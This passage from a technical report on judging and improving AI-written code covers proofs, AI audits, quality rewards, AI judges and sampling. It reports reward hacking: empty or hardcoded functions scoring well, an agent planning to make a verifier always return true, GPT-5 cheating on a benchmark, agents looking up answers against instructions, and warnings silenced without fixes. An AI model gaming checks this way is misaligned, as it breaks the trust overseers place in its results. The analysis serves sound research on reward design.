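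The benefit of a memory-safe language depends on the kind of software. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, memory errors account for 21 of the 29 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, but only three of the 121 in other languages. Memory safety does not stop a program from returning the wrong customer's invoice. Go and PHP, which are both memory-safe, had the lowest joint scores in the benchmark, at 13.9% and 10.4%. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this to the types of flaw in those tasks, so the scores do not show that the languages themselves lead to insecure code.

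### Formal proofs

A formal proof can establish that a program has a property for every possible input. For the invoice feature, the property might be

for every user *u* and every request *r*, if the program returns file *f*, then *f* is in Allowed(*u*),

where Allowed(*u*) is the set of files that user *u* may read. A proof of this statement would rule out both the stolen password list and the stolen invoice, including through requests that no tester has imagined.

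The proof depends on a threat model, a statement of what needs protection and what an attacker can do. If somebody defines Allowed(*u*) as everything in the invoice folder, the proof can succeed even though customers can read one another's invoices. If the proof assumes that every name in the folder refers to a file stored there, it does not cover a link that leads elsewhere, as in the LocalAI task. The proof also does not cover anything an attacker could learn from response times, unless the property includes them.

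These limits are less serious than they may seem, because stating the assumptions lets other people challenge them. The low scores for information exposure suggest that many failures begin with a policy nobody wrote down, and writing a proof requires somebody to write that policy. Good architecture also reduces the work of proving. If an architecture rule lets only one module read files, most of the proof can concentrate on that module. But programmers have to check the proof again whenever the module or the policy changes.

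### Audits by AI systems

An AI system can also audit a program by reading its code and looking for ways to attack it. An audit does not need a list of flaws in advance, as tests for known vulnerabilities do. A language model can also use function names, comments and documentation to work out what a program is supposed to protect, which most static analysers cannot do. For example, it might notice that the invoice feature never checks whether the customer owns the invoice.

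*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) describes such an audit system, which its developers used to study real applications built largely by AI. To check the system, two security researchers independently reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing its reports. It had already found every vulnerability they identified. It also found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web application used for security training. Some of these became public only after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them all.

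This is strong evidence that AI audits can find real flaws. The paper's estimate that the system misses fewer than 15% comes from applying the rule of three to a sample of 20 applications (3/20 is 15%), so it limits only the share of applications in which these two reviewers would find something the system missed. It does not limit the share of vulnerabilities missed, or account for flaws that both the reviewers and the system overlooked. A detection rate also excludes false alarms, which determine how much work an audit creates for the people who check its reports.

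Other evidence also supports using AI reviewers. Cognition's auditing agent, for example, found a vulnerability in merged code. The models that Sun and colleagues tested recognised 69.9% of the copied flaws in their own code, and could have repaired many of them before submitting it. Even if they had repaired all the flaws they recognised, about 30 of every 100 vulnerable solutions would have remained vulnerable. But Sun and colleagues asked only about code that contained the flaw, so their result does not show how often the models would have flagged safe code.

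A different model may find flaws that the model that wrote the code missed. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, at least one of the six models produced a secure solution for 44.0% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. The 44.0% is an upper limit on what choosing among the six solutions could achieve, because it relies on knowing afterwards which solution was secure. Attackers can use the same auditing systems on any code they can obtain, and a project that runs an audit has to repair the flaws it finds before attackers find them.

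## Using quality signals to train models and choose among their outputs

A quality check can help produce better code as well as grade it. Developers can reward a model in training for code that scores well on the check, or have the model write several solutions and keep the one that scores best. Both uses favour anything that raises the score, including changes that make the code no better.

### Adding quality to the test reward

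Let *T* be 1 if an attempt passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, and let *Q* be a quality score between 0 and 1, for example from a static analysis tool. The simplest way to reward both is a weighted sum:

*R* = *T* + *wQ*,

where *w* sets the importance of quality. A gated reward counts quality only if the tests pass:

*R* = *T*(1 + *wQ*).

Suppose *w* is 1 and a model makes ten attempts at a hard task. Two work, six contain a solution that fails, and two are empty functions. The tool gives the first eight a score of 0.5 and the empty functions a 1, because it detects no problems in an empty function. The table shows the rewards and the resulting GRPO advantages. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

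| Kind of attempt | Number | Sum | Advantage with the sum | Gated reward | Advantage with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 2 | 1.5 | +1.75 | 1.5 | +2.0 |
| Tries but fails | 6 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Empty function | 2 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

When the reward is the sum of the test and quality scores, training makes empty functions more likely even though they pass no tests, because an empty function always earns 1 while an attempt to solve the task earns 0.75 on average. More generally, if real attempts pass with probability *p* and have quality *q*, they earn *p* + *wq* on average, while an empty function earns *w*. Empty functions therefore earn more whenever *p* < *w*(1 − *q*). A smaller *w* helps, but the problem remains on tasks that the model almost never solves. The gate removes this problem because an attempt that fails the tests earns nothing.

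If the reward includes no test results, an empty function scores highest because it contains no flawed code. REAL, a training method that Kadam reviews, rewards a model for correct code in which program analysis finds no security or maintainability problems. When the reward covered only quality, the model produced empty code or comments. Kadam notes that the methods that avoided this collapse also rewarded correctness.

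REAL's notion of maintainability is narrow. Its maintainability detector, MyPy, checks whether a Python program uses values of the expected types, so it would miss four copies of a pricing rule. REAL also evaluated the trained model with the same detectors that had supplied the reward.

Masud and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers and found that fixed weighted sums were common. They advise against sums that let a good proxy score make up for failed tests. One method they describe, Posterior-GRPO, scores a model's reasoning only after its code has passed the tests.

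A gate is only as good as its tests. The following function passes all twelve of the online shop's tests, which use parcels of 0.5, 3 and 10 kg:

```
def fee(weight):
    return {0.5: 5, 3: 9, 10: 15}[weight]
```

It contains no decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 1, compared with 3 for either of the proper versions. A gated reward that favours low complexity would therefore score it higher, although it crashes on a 2 kg parcel. Models do exploit tests in this way. Kadam cites a training run in which an agent planned to make a verification function always return true. Kadam also cites a benchmark built to detect such tricks, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks.

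### A reward from static analysis alone

A gate can also prevent a model from learning on hard tasks, because every reward is zero if every attempt fails. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with diffusion language models, which refine a whole program over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. They compared a reward based on test results with one based on the score from Pylint, a static analysis tool. The Pylint reward required only that the output contain syntactically valid code.

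The model DiffuCoder did better on tests when trained with the Pylint reward than with the test reward. It solved 67.1% of problems in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 53.9%. The gains on two other benchmarks were below one percentage point. A second model, Dream-Coder, gained 1.8 points on HumanEval and almost nothing elsewhere.

Rewarding quality as measured by Pylint may have contributed little to the large gain, since DiffuCoder reached 65.2% on HumanEval with a reward that checked only whether the output contained any code. The test reward seems to have been unusually weak there, because almost every attempt at the hard training tasks failed. The results do show that training with a reward without tests can avoid the collapse seen in REAL. Requiring the output to contain valid code excludes empty answers, but not functions that return a constant. Ouyang and colleagues measured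 only correctness, so nobody knows whether the trained models wrote more maintainable code.

### Security tests as a training signal

A test that carries out an attack, when run alongside functional tests, is harder to satisfy with trivial code than a count of warnings. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to select training examples. Its 679 tasks came from vulnerabilities that developers had repaired in real Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. An AI system wrote the security tests, and the researchers validated each one by running it on the vulnerable and repaired versions of the code.

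Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and another strong model attempt the tasks. They kept the DeepSeek attempts that passed both the functional and the security tests, and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good work rather than from rewards. They leave reinforcement learning with these tests to future work.

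| Qwen3.5-4B | Python: works | Python: works and is secure | JavaScript and TypeScript: works | JavaScript and TypeScript: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained with human-written security tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| Trained with generated security tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |

Most of the improvement is in writing code that works. On the Python tasks, the share of working programs that were secure rose only from about one in six to about one in five. The study has no model trained on examples selected by functional tests alone, so it cannot show how much the security tests contributed.

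Generated tests also had a small advantage over human-written ones, two tasks on each of the two benchmarks. Only about half of the 679 tasks had human-written security tests, so the model trained with generated tests also had more varied tasks to learn from.

The comparison of the tests is more convincing. On 2,450 working solutions, the human-written and generated tests each caught more than 98% of the vulnerable code. But the human-written tests rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, usually because they required a detail of the original repair, while the generated tests rejected 2.8%. For 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the human-written tests rejected every secure solution, so a model trained with those tests would get no example of how to do the task safely. The true error rates may be higher, because the researchers assumed that a verdict was right whenever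 both kinds of test agreed.

Wang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes passed by looking up the answer. Agents retrieved the original implementation in 16% of 5,174 runs on the SusVibes benchmark, mostly from the project's version history, although their instructions prohibited this. Training on such runs would teach a model to search for the answer, so the researchers deleted the version history from their own tasks.

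### AI judges and rubrics

An AI judge is a language model that reads code and scores it, often against a rubric (a list of written criteria). It can use information that a metric ignores, such as the task description, comments and the meaning of names. For example, if the price of gift wrapping does not depend on shipping, according to the online shop's documentation, a judge that reads this can mark down a program that calculates both with one function, while a duplication metric would give that program a better score. A rubric can also replace a vague question about good design with a narrow one that has a clear answer, as FrontierCode's criteria do.

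Judges have their own biases. Kadam cites research in which they preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. Another study trained models with scores that imitate human preferences, and found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement. Neither study measured the quality of generated code, but a model trained on the scores of a judge with this bias might learn to pad its code with comments and unnecessary checks. Rewards based only on static analysis have the opposite effect and encourage short or empty code.

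In a controlled comparison of techniques for improving AI-written code, Kadam used Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge, with a correction for length. To check its scores, Kadam rated 440 pieces of generated code from 1 to 5 for readability and maintainability, and an engineer at the same company independently rated 383 of them. Neither knew which model or technique had produced the code.

| Ratings compared | Rank correlation |
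|---|---|
| Judge and Kadam | 0.79 |
| Kadam and the engineer | 0.66 |
| Judge and the average of both people | 0.72 |
| Judge and a second AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.72 |

The judge agreed with the human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. These correlations are far higher than those in the earlier readability study, where judges' scores were almost unrelated to human ratings for Python. A newer model and the correction for length may have helped. Kadam's sample also mixed code from strong and weak models, and large differences in quality are easier to agree on. Within a training run, a judge has to rank one model's attempts at a single task, which may differ much less. Agreement with reviewers also shows only that the judge's scores match their opinions, which may not predict how much effort later changes take.

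### Sampling several solutions

Developers can improve a model's output without training it by using best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* solutions to the same task and a ranker picks one. Kadam's ranker discards solutions that fail the tests shown in the task, then picks the one with the fewest and least serious warnings from Pylint and two security tools.

Sampling works because attempts differ. If 30% of a model's solutions are good and the ranker always recognises them, best-of-8 has a 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94% chance of producing a good one. Suppose a team of AI reviewers also calls the model eight times per task and produces good code 60% of the time. That is twice the rate of a single attempt, but less than the 94% that sampling achieves with eight calls. A fair comparison therefore needs a matched budget, meaning the same number of calls for both methods.

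Real rankers make mistakes, and more samples give them more chances to make one. If 5% of solutions are hollow code that passes the visible tests without any warnings, a set of four has an 18.5% chance of containing at least one, and a set of sixteen has a 56% chance. The ranker will then tend to choose the hollow code. This may have happened in Kadam's results, where two models passed fewer of HumanEval+'s hidden tests as the number of samples rose, while their warnings continued to fall.

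A method can also revise one solution and check each revision. An example in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) shows why the check has to cover more than security. A model given advice about attacks wrote a function to store values in a web response. The function blocked the attack but also rejected valid lists of languages. The paper's system, SecGent, writes functional and security tests before it generates any code, and accepts a repair only if it improves the result on one kind of test without lowering the other. Repairs under this rule raised the rate of working, secure code by up to 6.7% over SecGent without feedback, mostly by restoring functions that had stopped working. Al Mamun and Uddin measured this with a separate benchmark's tests, which SecGent never used.

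### The review of 628 studies and the comparison of 66 techniques

Most research on improving AI-written code would miss side effects like the rejected language lists if they affected a quality the study wasn't trying to improve. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, 526 measured correctness, but only 70 measured any quality other than the one they targeted. For example, nobody knows whether most techniques for making code more secure also make it harder to read.

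Kadam is the review's only author and relied on Claude Opus 5.5 to screen the papers and extract their findings. An engineer who rechecked a sample agreed with 85.6% of the extracted fields. Even if the model had missed such measurements in 14.4% of the 558 other studies, matching the rate of disagreement, about 150 studies would include them, still less than a quarter of those reviewed. The review also excludes 687 reports whose full text could not be retrieved.

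Kadam then tested 66 techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B, including special prompts, repair loops, teams of agents and extra training. Fifty-one of them scored higher than a single attempt on the quality they targeted. This count uses point estimates, so it includes differences that could be due to chance. Compared with best-of-*n*, which used about four calls per task, only one technique did better by more than the 95% margin of error, while 22 did worse by more than that margin and 43 fell within it.

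If none of the techniques differed from best-of-*n*, about 1.65 of the 66 (2.5%) would appear better by chance, so the single win is not evidence of a real advantage. The 43 techniques within the margin may still differ from best-of-*n*, because the typical margin for the main security measure was about 6 percentage points. The techniques also used different numbers of calls. When Kadam compared each family of techniques with a version of best-of-*n* that used a similar number of calls, the count that did better by point estimate rose from 16 to 19.

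For the 15 techniques aimed at readability and maintainability, the main measure was the Pylint score, and the best-of-*n* ranker also used Pylint to choose its solutions. That gave sampling an advantage unrelated to how maintainable the code was. The comparison is fairer for the 29 security techniques, because the main measure there was functional and security tests that the ranker never used.

### Measuring with a different instrument

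A separate experiment by Kadam shows how much the choice of instrument matters. One method, an analyser loop, showed the model up to three warnings at a time and kept a revision if it passed the visible tests and had fewer warnings. Another trained the model with GRPO, rewarding code that passed its tests and had no warnings, then took the best of four solutions. The table gives results for Gemma 4 31B.

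| Measure | Single attempt | Best of four | Analyser loop | GRPO, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per thousand lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 12.9 |
| Solutions with a security warning | 44.8% | 35.6% | 15.4% | 27.7% |
| AI judge's score (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 | 4.51 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 9.8 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Works and resists attacks | 49.5% | 55.4% | 56.3% | 56.2% |

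The first two rows count warnings, which all three methods used to improve or select code. The analyser loop is clearly the best on those rows, but the judge scored its code half a point lower than best-of-four's, and the code was not measurably more secure when attacked. GRPO also produced far fewer warnings than best-of-four, but the differences on the last three rows were within the margin of error. Someone who looked only at warnings would therefore overestimate how much both methods had improved the code.

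A model can remove an analysis tool's warning without fixing the fault behind it, for example by renaming a variable, splitting a function at an arbitrary point or deleting the code that triggered it. Running the tool again cannot reveal this, because the warning is gone. Kadam cites a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had passed the security analyser CodeQL. In the comparison of 66 techniques, 23 of the 29 security techniques produced code with fewer warnings than best-of-*n*, but only 6 produced a higher share of working, secure code.

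The second instrument must also measure something different from the first. SonarQube would be a poor check on the analyser loop, because in Kadam's setup it imports reports from the tools that drive the loop. A judge from another company or a test that carries out an attack is more independent, but any instrument stops being a useful check once developers use its results to select models.

Both methods also lowered Gemma's score on HumanEval+ by 8 to 10 points, from the 96.1% it got with a single attempt. Neither method lowered its score on programming contests held after the model was trained. Kadam suggests that the model may have seen HumanEval+ in training, or that its score may have been so high that it could do little but fall.

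In the single-call experiment, all four models produced more warnings per thousand lines when told to write good code than without that instruction, and their complexity scores hardly changed. The quality prompts in SlopCodeBench did lower erosion, perhaps because they named specific faults to avoid.

### Quality and model capability

Choosing a stronger model may improve quality more than any of these techniques. Kadam found that, across thirteen current models, the ones that solved more contest problems also produced fewer maintainability warnings (*r* = −0.96) and security warnings (*r* = −0.97), and got higher scores from the judge (*r* = 0.90). Their code was not noticeably more efficient (*r* = 0.22). On SlopCodeBench, which covers work on whole projects, models that completed more tasks had lower erosion (*r* = −0.97).

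These correlations may make the trend look smoother than it is. In the tests on whole projects, three of the models completed 10% to 18% of tasks and the other ten completed 55% to 77%. Two groups so far apart can produce a very high correlation even if capability and quality are unrelated within each group. The trend therefore supports choosing a leading model over a weak one, but it does not show that the next release will write cleaner code than the current one. In Orlanski and colleagues' data, erosion rose between successive Claude models.

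Choosing the best of several attempts can make up for a weaker model on some measures. With best-of-four, the weaker model gpt-oss-120b produced 21.8 maintainability warnings per thousand lines, about as many as Claude Opus 5.5 did in a single attempt (21.4). But 48.1% of its programs worked and resisted attacks, compared with 74.9% for Opus. A ranker only chooses among attempts, so it cannot add a defence that none of them contains.

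### Rewarding code for the cost of later changes

All these signals come from assessing code soon after a model writes it. The effort needed to change the code later would be a more accurate measure of maintainability, but it may take months or years to observe, and by then a newer model will often have replaced the one that wrote the code.

Waiting would not solve the problem, because GRPO compares many attempts at the same task and a project merges at most one of them, so the others have no later history to measure. Even the merged attempt is hard to score. If adding a new shipping option takes six hours instead of two, someone has to work out which of perhaps forty earlier commits caused the delay. Masud and colleagues describe a milder form of this difficulty in long repair tasks, where a single test result after many steps gives little indication of which steps helped.

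Simulated follow-on tasks could shorten the wait. After an attempt passes its tests, other agents could each make one of *m* changes to the code, and the training system could record the average cost:

*K̂* = (1/*m*) Σ *K*(*P*, *c*ⱼ), *R* = *T*(1 − *wK̂*),

with each cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the shop's program, lowering the limit of the middle band takes one edit in the table version and four in the copied version. If five edits count as the maximum cost and *w* is 0.5, the two versions earn 0.9 and 0.6, although they pass the same twelve tests. Every attempt faces the same changes, so their costs are directly comparable.

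The result still depends on which changes the designers choose. They could take requests from the histories of real projects, as BOBA-Bench does, but users' requests depend partly on what the software's existing design made possible. A history also contains only one of the ways a project might have developed.

The simulation would also take a lot of compute. In a batch of 1,024 attempts of which a quarter pass, giving each passing attempt five follow-on tasks adds 1,280 agent runs and more than doubles the total. The results would also be noisy. Suppose a successor succeeds 60% of the time on one program and 54% on another, a gap similar to the one that Patel and colleagues found for two of their four models. For that gap to equal two standard errors, each program would need about 540 follow-on runs. Training can average over many programs, so it doesn't need this precision for every pair,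 but five pass-or-fail results provide very little information about any one program. Counting tokens or edits might give a clearer signal, because these vary even when every successor succeeds.

A model could also learn to exploit the simulation. If the follow-on tasks were predictable, it could add options for those changes and make the program more complicated for everyone else. It might also learn to write code that suits one successor model but confuses people, since the reward would not measure human effort. Designers could vary the tasks and successors during training, then test the final model with new tasks and successors, including human programmers.
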